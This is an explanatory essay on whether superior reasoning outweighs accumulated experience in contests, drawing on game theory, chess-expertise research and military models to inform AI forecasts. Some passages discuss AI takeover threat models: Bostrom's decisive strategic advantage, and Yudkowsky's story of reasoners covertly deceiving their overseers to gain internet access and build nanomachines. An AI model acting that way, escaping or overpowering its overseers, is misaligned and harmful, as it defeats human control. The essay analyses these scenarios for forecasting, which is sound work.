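# Does superior general reasoning beat accumulated domain experience in adversarial settings?

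## What is being compared, and why AI forecasts depend on it

One side in a contest may beat another because it reasons better or because it has more experience. General reasoning is the ability to find good solutions to problems one has not practised. Domain experience is the knowledge and skill a person or machine gains by acting in a particular field and seeing the results. Psychologists, historians, military researchers and computer scientists have gathered evidence on which counts for more in adversarial settings, where an opponent gains from one's failure and adapts to what one does. The answer matters for AI forecasts because a future AI system might reason better than any person and still be new to most of the fields it enters.

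Isaac Newton's pursuit of the counterfeiter William Chaloner was a contest between general reasoning and domain experience. According to the Royal Mint Museum, Newton came to the Mint in the Tower of London in April 1696, after more than thirty years as a scholar in Cambridge. As Warden, he had to bring coin clippers and forgers to justice. He petitioned the Treasury to relieve him of this duty, in the summer of 1696 according to the Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry*. The petition, which the Newton Project has transcribed, says he had no "competent assistance" for work "so vexatious & dangerous".

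Chaloner had been forging money for years and had already escaped several prosecutions. By his own admission, he made about £30,000 in forged money, according to Thomas Levenson (2009). Newton first arrested him in September 1697, seventeen months into the job, but Chaloner was released. APS News' *March 16, 1699* (2011) attributes the release to influential friends; by other accounts, he paid the key witness to disappear to Scotland. Chaloner also accused Newton of incompetence or fraud, both before Parliament and in a printed pamphlet. Newton then spent most of two years questioning suspects and building a network of informers, which eventually extended into Chaloner's prison cell. The trial, in March 1699, took about an hour, and Chaloner was hanged that month.

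Newton, the newcomer, won, but it is hard to say why. Levenson sees in the investigation the same concentration and logical order that Newton brought to physics. But by the time of the trial, Newton also had almost three years of practice, an office of state, allies in Parliament and informers whose lives depended on him. Levenson calls the trial "something of a sham". The witnesses described Chaloner striking six denominations of gold and silver coin in a single day, which almost certainly did not happen that way. Nobody knows how Newton would have fared in his first summer at the Mint, without informers or the Crown's backing.

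### Reasoning, experience and opponents who react

Psychologists have long tied intelligence to unfamiliar problems. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) quote a 1937 book on aptitude testing that defines intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems". *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement signed by fifty-two researchers and published in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. The word "general" has an empirical basis, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Tests of general cognitive ability draw on this common element and are the usual, rough measure of general reasoning in people.

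Gignac and Szodorai argue that a task must be novel to test intelligence. In their example, a typical adult can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, but two college students who practised for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82. By then, their scores measured expertise rather than a general capacity. Gignac and Szodorai define expertise as mastery of a body of knowledge through extensive practice. Such gains also tend not to transfer to other tasks. In another study they cite, training on digits did not improve people's memory for letters.

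In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes the same distinction for machines. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met, along with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited training data, it could master any video game with almost no ability to generalise. Chollet concludes that a developer can produce skill by supplying data or built-in knowledge, and he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of the abilities that make up intelligence.

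The disagreement affects what "beating experience" could mean. A better reasoner might act well at the first encounter, without practice. Or they might lose at first but need far fewer encounters than other people to catch up. The second possibility concerns sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If Newton's case is evidence for either, it is evidence for fast learning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) restates Chollet's definition on the assumption that data, computing power and time are unlimited, so learners differ only in their algorithms. An investigator of forgers cannot make that assumption, because forgers hide what they do.

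The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that an opponent bluffs and changes policy once you begin to see through it, while nature, however hard to understand, does neither. A physicist can therefore take as long as needed and succeed with a few good ideas, but a chess player can lose the game by making one mistake against an alert adversary. Wiener described the chess player as "governed more by his worst moments than by his best moments", and said that he himself did effective work in science but was ruined at chess by carelessness. He also thought that scientists' habit of assuming an honest enemy makes them easy to fool in war and politics. More than a century earlier, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz had drawn a similar distinction in *On War* between the mechanical arts, which work on inanimate matter, and war, which works against "a living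 and reacting force".

It isn't obvious which side this favours. An opponent who keeps changing makes old experience less useful, which should help the newcomer. But some tricks are very hard to foresee unless you have already fallen for them, which should help the veteran. Some cases are only partly adversarial. Wiener mentions germs, which may mutate just as medicine seems to have beaten them but don't intend to mislead doctors.

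### Four sources of advantage

Arguments about clever newcomers often fail to separate four things that can win a contest: reasoning, experience, technology and numbers. Technology means tools, weapons, software and any other equipment that one side has and the other lacks. Numbers means people, money, copies of a program, or more hours of work in the same week. Newton had some of each by 1699, so the verdict alone does not show how much each contributed.

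The four also turn into one another over time. Good reasoning can produce better technology, and technology lets someone benefit from other people's past reasoning and experience without having either. A soldier can use a guided missile without knowing how its designers got it to steer. A newcomer who reads a predecessor's case files gains experience secondhand. A fair comparison therefore has to account for what each side had when the contest began and what it acquired along the way.

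Reasoning is even harder to separate from other advantages in AI systems. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. A program that has played millions of games this way has extensive experience, even if it is only a week old, so its victory over a human champion is not evidence that reasoning beats experience. A system that runs as a thousand simultaneous copies has an advantage in numbers. One trained on most of the published literature on a subject has a great deal of second-hand experience, but perhaps none of its own.

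### Why forecasts about AI depend on the answer

Suppose that an AI system reasons much better than people but has no experience in a field such as military planning or bargaining between states. If reasoning can substitute for experience, the system could outplay the professionals soon after it starts. If it can't, the system must first learn, and it can learn only as fast as results come in. A computer can finish a game of chess in a fraction of a second, but a military campaign takes months, and afterward it may still be unclear which decisions were good.

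Suppose a human expert has spent twenty years in a field that produces one informative result a month, for a total of 240. A system with ten times the expert's sample efficiency would need 24 results to match the expert, which would take two years however quickly the system thinks between results. It could shorten the wait by running many trials at once, practising in a simulation, or studying records of what happened to others. Each of these has its own limits, and an opponent may be able to interfere with them, for instance by keeping its real methods out of the records. A system whose reasoning could replace all 240 results would not have to wait.

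The largest claim in this area concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI system that wrecked civilisation but perished in the process would not meet this demanding standard. The standard also depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (EA Forum, 2020).

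Bostrom's definition does not specify where the advantages come from. Anyone who expects better reasoning to quickly give a system a decisive strategic advantage must believe that the system can turn reasoning into weapons, money, allies and skill faster than its opponents can react. A sceptic expects the need for real-world results to hold the system back.

### The measures researchers use

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two quantities go together across a group. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no linear relation, and at either extreme one quantity predicts the other exactly. The square of r is the share of the variance (a measure of how widely people differ) in one quantity that the other explains. If reasoning scores and playing strength correlate at r = 0.24, reasoning explains 0.24², or about 6%, of the variance in strength. At that correlation, if both quantities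 follow the bell curve, the better reasoner of two players picked at random will be the stronger player about 58% of the time. A correlation also depends on who is in the group. In a club where every member had practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences in strength between members, even if it had greatly improved everyone's play.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people within a narrow band of ability. Take an agency that hires only applicants with high test scores. Among its staff, reasoning may seem to matter little, since the people with low scores never got in. The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case, where the agency selects on test scores alone and performance rises with them in a straight line. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores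 among the staff divided by the spread among the applicants. The correlation among the staff is then

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the original spread reduces a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28, and the share of variance explained from 25% to about 8%. The same distortion can affect studies of experience. A study of people who all have twenty to twenty-five years in a profession can provide little evidence about the value of the first five.

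Chess players and programs have an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99, or 99 points out of 100 games. The rating summarises results and is silent on whether a player got them by talent or by thirty years of study. Chess also has the odds game, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. The handicap at which the two sides score equally shows how large an initial disadvantage the stronger player's skill can make up.

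Researchers usually measure the accuracy of event forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same version.

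### What an ideal test would look like

An ideal test would vary reasoning and experience independently. It would include strong and weak reasoners at both high and low levels of experience, and match the strong reasoners with little experience against the weaker ones with a lot. Both sides would have equal technology and numbers, be free to adapt, and have something to lose. The contest would run long enough to show when, if ever, the less experienced side caught up, because a single match gives only one point on the learning curve.

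No one can carry out this full design with people. Experimenters can randomly assign small amounts of practice, but they cannot assign reasoning ability. Outside the laboratory, reasoning ability and experience are hard to separate because quick learners get more from each year of work, and employers keep and promote the people who do well. Each available kind of evidence satisfies part of the design.

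| Kind of evidence | Do reasoning and experience vary separately? | Does the opponent adapt? | Are technology and numbers equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational studies of skill | Researchers can measure both but assign neither | In games such as chess | Usually |
| Field studies of experts | Seldom; experts are also survivors of selection | In some professions | Varies |
| Forecasting tournaments | In part | Mostly not; events rarely respond to the forecasters | Roughly |
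| Military tests | In part; recruits take aptitude tests before they serve | Depends on the task | Usually |
| Wars | No | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Contests with AI systems | In principle, because developers control the training | If opponents get time to study the system | Depends on the rules |

Another difficulty is that people differ in reasoning ability only within a limited range, and a correlation within that range may not hold for a system far above it. Contests with AI systems can involve much larger gaps in ability, but so far the cleanest contests have been games, where the rules stay fixed and a program can practise as often as its developers like.

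## What theory says reasoning can and cannot replace

Some mathematical results hold for any reasoner, including one far above human level. The most relevant ones concern zero-sum games, learning from observation, chaotic systems and battles between forces of unequal size. Each relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real contests.

### An opponent nobody can outwit

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal their coins together. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ. If the second player tosses a fair coin instead of choosing a side, the coins will match half the time on average whatever the first player does, so a genius and a beginner would both average zero.

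The fair toss is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-sided game of pure conflict guarantees a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of options has such a strategy. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) defines a player's exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and the player's result against the most damaging possible opponent. A player who tosses fairly has an exploitability of zero, while one who always shows heads can lose a penny every round.

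The fair tosser can't win on average either. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran 43 rock-paper-scissors programs against each other in matches of 1,000 throws. The program that threw at random roughly broke even against every opponent. The most successful program, Greenberg, looked for patterns in its opponents' past throws and finished an average of 288 points ahead. Some of the 43 programs were deliberately weak, which accounts for part of that margin.

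Defending yourself this way takes no experience and no insight into the opponent. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that gets a language model to randomise properly. With this method, the model kept its average score near zero over 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against programs built to exploit patterns, even though only the programs had access to the history of play.

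### What it takes to exploit a weakness

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time, with each round independent of the others. A player who knows this can show heads every time, match in 60% of rounds and earn 0.2 pennies per round. But the player has to notice the bias first. Each head favours the 60% hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail changes the odds by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Logarithms turn these factors into quantities that add up, so the average evidence per round is

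0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or about 150 rounds. That is only an average: after 150 rounds, luck will leave the evidence favouring a fair coin about one time in ten.

A better reasoner cannot learn more from the same tosses, because this calculation already uses all the information they contain about the two hypotheses. The player needs many more rounds when the bias is smaller, about 600 at 55% heads compared with about 36 at 70%.

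Reasoning and experience can both improve the starting odds. A veteran who has met many players who favour heads might start at 4 to 1 in favour of the bias and need only 80 rounds. A newcomer might reach the same odds by working out why people would favour heads. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 against the bias, because it is one of many possible patterns, needs about 380 rounds.

The player could start betting on heads before reaching 20 to 1, since this loses nothing on average against a fair coin. But the opponent may be setting a trap and switch to tails once the player commits. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a cautious procedure in which the player uses the equilibrium strategy for a set number of rounds, records what the opponent does, and exploits only a clear weakness. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a program that switched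 from equilibrium play to exploitation in this way earned significantly more against weak opponents than one that only played the equilibrium strategy.

Professional athletes do not play at equilibrium, but they seem to be fairly close. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too seldom. Both also switched between options more often than a random process would, which makes the next choice easier to guess. By a rough estimate, fixing these errors would win a baseball team up to two more games in a 162-game season and a football team a little over half a game in a 16-game season. The study covers only pitch type and the choice between running and passing, so a clever newcomer might find larger gains elsewhere, such as in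 designing new plays.

Some AI models find patterns faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs with exploitable habits. Against the programs that did not adapt, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 got close to their best win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar rate, so the models' advantage was mostly in needing fewer rounds to learn. Against the most complex of these programs, both people and models won about as often as chance would predict, although it too had an exploitable pattern.

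A reasoner can also know the equilibrium and fail to play it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six language models on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In every reply Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model computed the right mixture and then argued for a single action anyway. With a random number generator available, four of the six models still let an opponent gain about 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, used the generator in most rounds and had no statistically detectable weakness.

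### Randomness as a defence against computing power

People are bad at producing random sequences, and a computer may generate its "random" numbers from a short seed. An extremely powerful reasoner could exploit this. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved that equilibrium play over n rounds requires n truly random bits. Suppose an opponent has 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds and makes up the difference with a program that the reasoner knows. The reasoner lists all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible bit sequences, crosses off those that the play so far has ruled out, and bets each round on the move that most of the remaining sequences would produce. In each round, the reasoner either is likely to win or can cross off a large share of the list, and it finishes at least 100 pennies ahead on average.

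The list has more than 10²⁷⁰ entries, so no physical computer could go through it. Budinich and Fortnow also proved that when both players have realistic limits on computing time, a short random seed is enough for nearly unexploitable play, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody had proved at the time that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the analysis from matching pennies to repeated two-player games of pure conflict in general.

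A weak player with a good random number generator can therefore keep a far better reasoner from gaining an advantage in a game that consists only of guessing. The guarantee holds only when there are two sides and one gains whatever the other loses. With three players, two can combine against the third, and randomising won't protect that player.

### Learning from very little data

A coin toss contains almost no information about the person who tossed it, but a photograph can contain millions of bits, of which people may use only a tiny fraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument through a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code at about one bit per second. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, and starts again ten years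 later.

By then, scientists have narrowed the theories down to two, and the first 128 bits of the new message favour the theory that the messages are pictures of a world with five spatial dimensions. From later pictures, they work out that world's physics and eventually the psychology of the aliens sending the pictures, who are slow and not very bright. The humans persuade the aliens to give them internet access and build nanomachines in the aliens' world before the aliens suspect anything. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

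Yudkowsky accepts that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is generous, since twenty well-chosen bits could single out one hypothesis among a million, and the first picture in the story has more than four million bits. To get anywhere near the limit, a reasoner would have to consider every hypothesis that a computer could express, which would take infinite computing power. The humans in the story also benefit from having half a billion years to think during three of the aliens' days, from reading some of the aliens' physics papers, and from the aliens not knowing that they have an opponent.

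A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple video could not support such a deduction. The underlying limit follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If A and B predict the same data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many frames arrive or how clever the viewer is. For example, a camera on a steadily accelerating spaceship would record the same falling apple as a camera on Earth. The viewer also couldn't see two apples attract each other. The gravitational force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts to measure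 such a force.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, and titotal argued that the video could not move it to the top. The right list is still valuable because a reasoner can use it to choose the next experiment. With 1,000 equally likely explanations and tests that each rule out half of those remaining, ten tests are enough. Checking the explanations one by one would take about 500 tests on average. Good reasoning can thus make most of the experiments unnecessary, but someone still has to run the other ten.

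Opponents can make those ten much harder to carry out by hiding information. If a poker player bets the same amount with a strong hand as with a bluff, the size of the bet doesn't show which one it is. An army can hide its plans in the same way by holding the same exercises every spring, whether or not it plans to attack. A newcomer facing such an opponent can't solve the problem by analyzing the bets or exercises better, and needs a different source of information, such as a spy.

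### Systems that magnify small errors

Someone who knows all the rules may still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial measurement grow exponentially. Suppose the error starts at size e, grows by a factor of g at each step and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E. The forecast then lasts

N = ln(E/e) / ln g

steps. Because the initial error appears only inside a logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed number of steps.

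Heninger (2023) wrote *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It describes a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. If two balls start on almost the same path, they hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold by the next disk. The forecast fails once the gap is about 2 centimetres. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can therefore predict about three bounces. Reducing the error to a thousandth of a millimetre extends the forecast to about six bounces, and reducing it to the width of an atom extends it to about twelve. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from going much further, so even an ideal physicist with ideal instruments could predict less than four times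 as many bounces as that player.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to the weather and say that simulations of it become useless after about ten days. They apply it more tentatively to people. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate anyone precisely over a long period. They say it is not yet known whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable when its exact course is not. For example, London's average July rainfall is well known, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

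A player can control the ball without predicting its path far ahead. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. They score well without predicting twelve bounces, which seems to be evidence against a ceiling on skill, though Heninger takes their technique as evidence for one. Quick, frequent corrections would also make long forecasts unnecessary. If a player could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre, but each nudge would shrink it again, so it would never build up.

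Chaos limits how far ahead either side in a contest can plan, so it should reduce the better planner's advantage. A side that observes and reacts faster can still benefit from the chaos, but only if it can influence events and not just forecast them.

### Fighting a larger force

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which every fighter can aim at any enemy. One side has A fighters, each of whom disables α enemies per unit of time. The other has B fighters, each of whom disables β. The numbers then fall at the rates

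dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Under these equations, αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the effectiveness per fighter to match its opponent. The ratio is squared because the larger side has three times as many people shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over three times as many targets.

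If 1,000 fighters meet 3,000 who are equally effective, the larger side destroys the smaller one and loses about 170. If the 1,000 are nine times as effective, the two sides wipe each other out. If they are ten times as effective, they win with about 316 fighters left.

The square law fails when fighters cannot all engage at once, as in a narrow pass where they fight one against one, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. In these cases the advantage of numbers is linear, so a threefold edge in effectiveness is enough to offset a threefold disadvantage in numbers. The model also ignores reinforcements and surrender, and most armies stop fighting long before they lose every soldier.

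A good commander can try to make the law's assumptions false. If the 1,000 can split their 3,000 enemies into three equal groups and fight them one at a time, they need only three times the enemy's effectiveness instead of nine. The manoeuvre is then worth as much as tripling every soldier's effectiveness, but it works only if the enemy fails to keep its forces together. A commander who can't divide the enemy needs better weapons or training, and both take time to acquire.

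### Where reasoning should win quickly

Matching pennies is unusual because an equilibrium player gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes. This changes if the opponent has a third option, "pass", which always costs them a penny. If the opponent passes 10% of the time, an equilibrium player who knows only the rules and has never watched anyone play gains an average of 0.1 pennies per round, starting in the first round.

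Chess, Go and poker have many options of this kind, which lose against any good reply. The more strategies a game allows, the less likely human players are to have found the best ones, however long they have practised. A better reasoner can therefore win without studying the particular opponent. If the rules are known, the reasoner can work out the consequences of a move in advance. If simulation also takes little compute, the reasoner can try out thousands of ideas before the first real match, though such self-play counts as experience.

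Reasoning should therefore overtake experience fastest in board games, and perhaps in finding flaws in software that an attacker can copy and run privately. It should take longer in negotiations with a secretive government, where the important facts are hidden and each informative response may take weeks. A better reasoner should have only a small advantage in forecasting a chaotic system many steps ahead, and none in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who randomises properly.

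War is harder to classify. The range of possible strategies is enormous, which favours the better reasoner, and a surprising plan can divide a larger army. But a commander can't easily and accurately simulate how enemy soldiers will behave under fire, and most commanders see only a few major battles in a lifetime.

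## Correlational studies of intelligence and practice

Psychologists disagree about how much experts owe to ability and how much to practice. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, trace the dispute to a 1993 study of violinists and pianists by K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. The most accomplished musicians reported an average of about 10,000 hours of solitary practice by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished. Ericsson's group called this deliberate practice, meaning structured work meant to improve performance rather than playing for money or pleasure. They concluded that it largely accounts for differences in how good people eventually become. Ericsson later argued that general ability helps beginners but matters less as they acquire specialised knowledge, and that IQ does not correlate with expert performance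 in fields such as chess.

Hambrick and colleagues accept that nobody is born an expert and that practice can improve a person's performance enormously. They ask a different question, which is whether people who have practised more are better than people who have practised less. If every member of a chess club improved with each hour of study, but the slow learners studied the most to keep up, the member with the most hours could still be the weakest player.

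In a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, hours of practice correlated with chess rating at r = 0.42, accounting for 18% of the variance in rating. The players who had become masters reported that it took them between 3,016 and 23,608 hours. People misremember their hours, but probably not badly enough to explain an eightfold gap.

In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled 88 studies. In their corrected figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, replied that Macnamara and her colleagues had measured something much broader than deliberate practice. By his definition, deliberate practice requires a clear goal, a task the learner can do alone, immediate feedback, repetition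 and individual guidance from a teacher. The 88 studies also covered activities such as attending lectures and watching sport on television.

Ericsson and a colleague kept only 14 of the studies and got an average correlation of 0.54. They then corrected it for measurement error, since random errors in either measure weaken a correlation. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. They assumed reliabilities of 0.60 for practice and 0.80 for performance, which gives

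0.54 / √(0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.78,

or 61% of the variance. But Ericsson had previously put the reliability of practice estimates at around 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.8, the corrected correlation is about 0.68, and practice explains 46%. Whether practice accounts for most of the differences between people therefore depends partly on how well they remember their hours. The 14 studies also provide little support for Ericsson's emphasis on teachers, because practice without one predicted performance almost as well (0.51 compared with 0.56).

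Practice in other fields may help too. Hambrick and colleagues cite a comparison of 83 international medallists with 83 non-medallists of the same age, sex and sport. By age 18, the medallists had trained an average of 948 fewer hours in their main sport and had spent more time on other sports. They may have avoided injury and burnout, or trying several sports may have helped them find one that suited them.

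### Intelligence in chess

Scientists tend to have high IQs, but Ericsson pointed out that universities select students partly by tests that resemble IQ tests. High scores might therefore give people access to training without making them better at the work. In *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in chess, because chess clubs have no entrance exam. They combined seven studies with 485 participants and found that chess players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which means the average player outscores about 69% of non-players. The gap fell to 0.38 when they excluded the one study that had not matched the groups on education.

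Access to training can't explain this gap, but bright people may be more likely to take up chess or stay with it. Chess might also make people brighter, although *Does Far Transfer Exist?* presents evidence against this.

The gap also doesn't show that the brighter players win. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with about 1,800 players, according to Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016). Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems, correlated with chess skill at r = 0.24. An earlier analysis of six chess studies found an average correlation of 0.49 between practice and performance, so practice explains about four times as much of the variance in chess skill as fluid reasoning does.

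Most theories of chess expertise hold that practice helps because players store patterns in memory. By one estimate, an expert knows between 10,000 and 100,000 arrangements of pieces and the moves and plans that go with them. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe well-known evidence for this in *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (2007). After a brief look at a position, experts can reproduce it far better than weaker players can, but they lose almost all of this advantage if the experimenter scrambles the pieces, because their memory for chess depends on having seen similar positions before.

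### Does practice erase the effect of ability?

Ericsson's theory predicts that the gap between quick and slow learners will close as both gain experience. The rival view is that ability continues to help, so the gap persists or even widens. In one version, ability and practice multiply each other, so a more able beginner would have no advantage on the first day but would gain more from each hour of practice.

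Chess provides some of the best evidence for Ericsson's view that intelligence matters less as people gain skill. In Burgoyne's data, fluid reasoning correlated with skill at 0.32 among weaker players and 0.14 among stronger ones. But the weaker players were mostly children and the stronger ones mostly adults, so age could explain the difference.

Range restriction could also contribute, since players with less ability may give up before they become strong. Under the standard formula, it would be the whole explanation only if strong players' reasoning scores were about 42% as spread out as weaker players'. In a study of young players by Bilalić and colleagues, the figure was 78%, which would reduce a correlation of 0.32 only to about 0.25. But the formula assumes selection by test scores alone, and strong players also differ from weaker ones in how much they have practised.

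Outside chess, the evidence that ability stops mattering is weak. Hambrick and colleagues found 15 relevant studies in games, music, sports, science, medicine and aviation, and only three supported the idea at all. Ericsson had cited a study of musicians in which reasoning scores correlated with achievement at 0.25 in high-school bands, 0.24 among university music students and 0.12 at a conservatory. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but it was almost identical to the second, and the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

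Bilalić and colleagues showed that selection can hide or even reverse the effect of ability. They recruited 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire, gave them four parts of a standard IQ test, and measured their chess skill with puzzles and two other tasks. They estimated practice from interviews, parents' questionnaires and diaries the children kept for about half a year. Across the whole group, practice was the best predictor of skill, but IQ still predicted performance on two of the three chess measures after allowing for practice.

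Twenty-three of the children competed regularly in tournaments. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the rest, and they had typically practised for about 630 hours, compared with 80. Within this elite group, children with higher IQs tended to have lower chess ratings (r = −0.51) and to have practised less (r = −0.44). Holding practice constant weakens the correlation between IQ and rating to about −0.32, which could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

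These results don't show that intelligence made these children worse at chess. A child could join the elite through unusual ability or unusual amounts of practice, but a child with neither was unlikely to get in. This kind of selection can produce a negative correlation between ability and practice even when both help. Michigan State University compares strong chess players to professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. Height may not distinguish the best players from the rest, but it helped most of them become professionals.

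*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and co-authors, 2019) combined up to 22 years of ratings for 90 Austrian chess players with their intelligence test results and the number of tournament games each played. It found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and kept their skill better in old age. According to Inverse's *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, practice alone explained 34% of the variance in ratings and intelligence 5%, while a model that let the two interact explained 47%. Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, suggests in a University of Graz article that numerical intelligence helps players calculate moves in positions they have not memorised.

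These results would support the multiplying model, but the statistician Bruno Wiesend challenges them in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022). He objects that the players took the intelligence tests only once and that the model treated repeated ratings of the same person as independent. He applied the model to 90 German players and, like Vaci and colleagues, found that those who played more games had higher ratings. But when he gave each player an individual learning curve, the number of games made no difference in adulthood. Good players may enter more tournaments, which would explain the first result.

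Wiesend's German data contained no IQ scores, so he could not check whether intelligence increases the benefit of practice. The journal's editors reviewed his complaint and left the article unchanged. His test still casts doubt on tournament games as a measure of practice, and the finding about intelligence depends on that measure.

Even if ability and practice do multiply, the time a newcomer needs to catch up depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose skill rises in proportion to hours of practice, and one player gains twice as much per hour as another. The faster learner will match a veteran of 10,000 hours after 5,000. But returns to practice usually shrink. If skill rises with the logarithm of hours, and the faster learner gains twice as much from each tenfold increase, the two will be level after only 100 hours, because

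2 × log₁₀ 100 = log₁₀ 10,000.

The same twofold advantage in learning can therefore save half the veteran's hours or 99% of them.

### Ability and experience at work

Studies of employees are much larger than studies of chess players, but most jobs are not contests, and the usual measure of performance is a supervisor's rating. The best-known estimates come from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. According to *Schmidt & Hunter (1998) Meta-Analysis Explained*, published by Plum, a company that sells hiring tests, the review found that job performance had a correlation of 0.51 with general mental ability and 0.18 with experience.

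Later researchers have lowered the first figure twice. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues combined earlier analyses of twentieth-century data and got 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then put the figure for this century at 0.22, based on 153 samples and 40,740 people. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* lists the revised estimates for other predictors, including job knowledge tests and work samples, in which people perform some of the job's tasks.

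| Predictor | Correlation with job performance | Share of variance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 26% | Plum |
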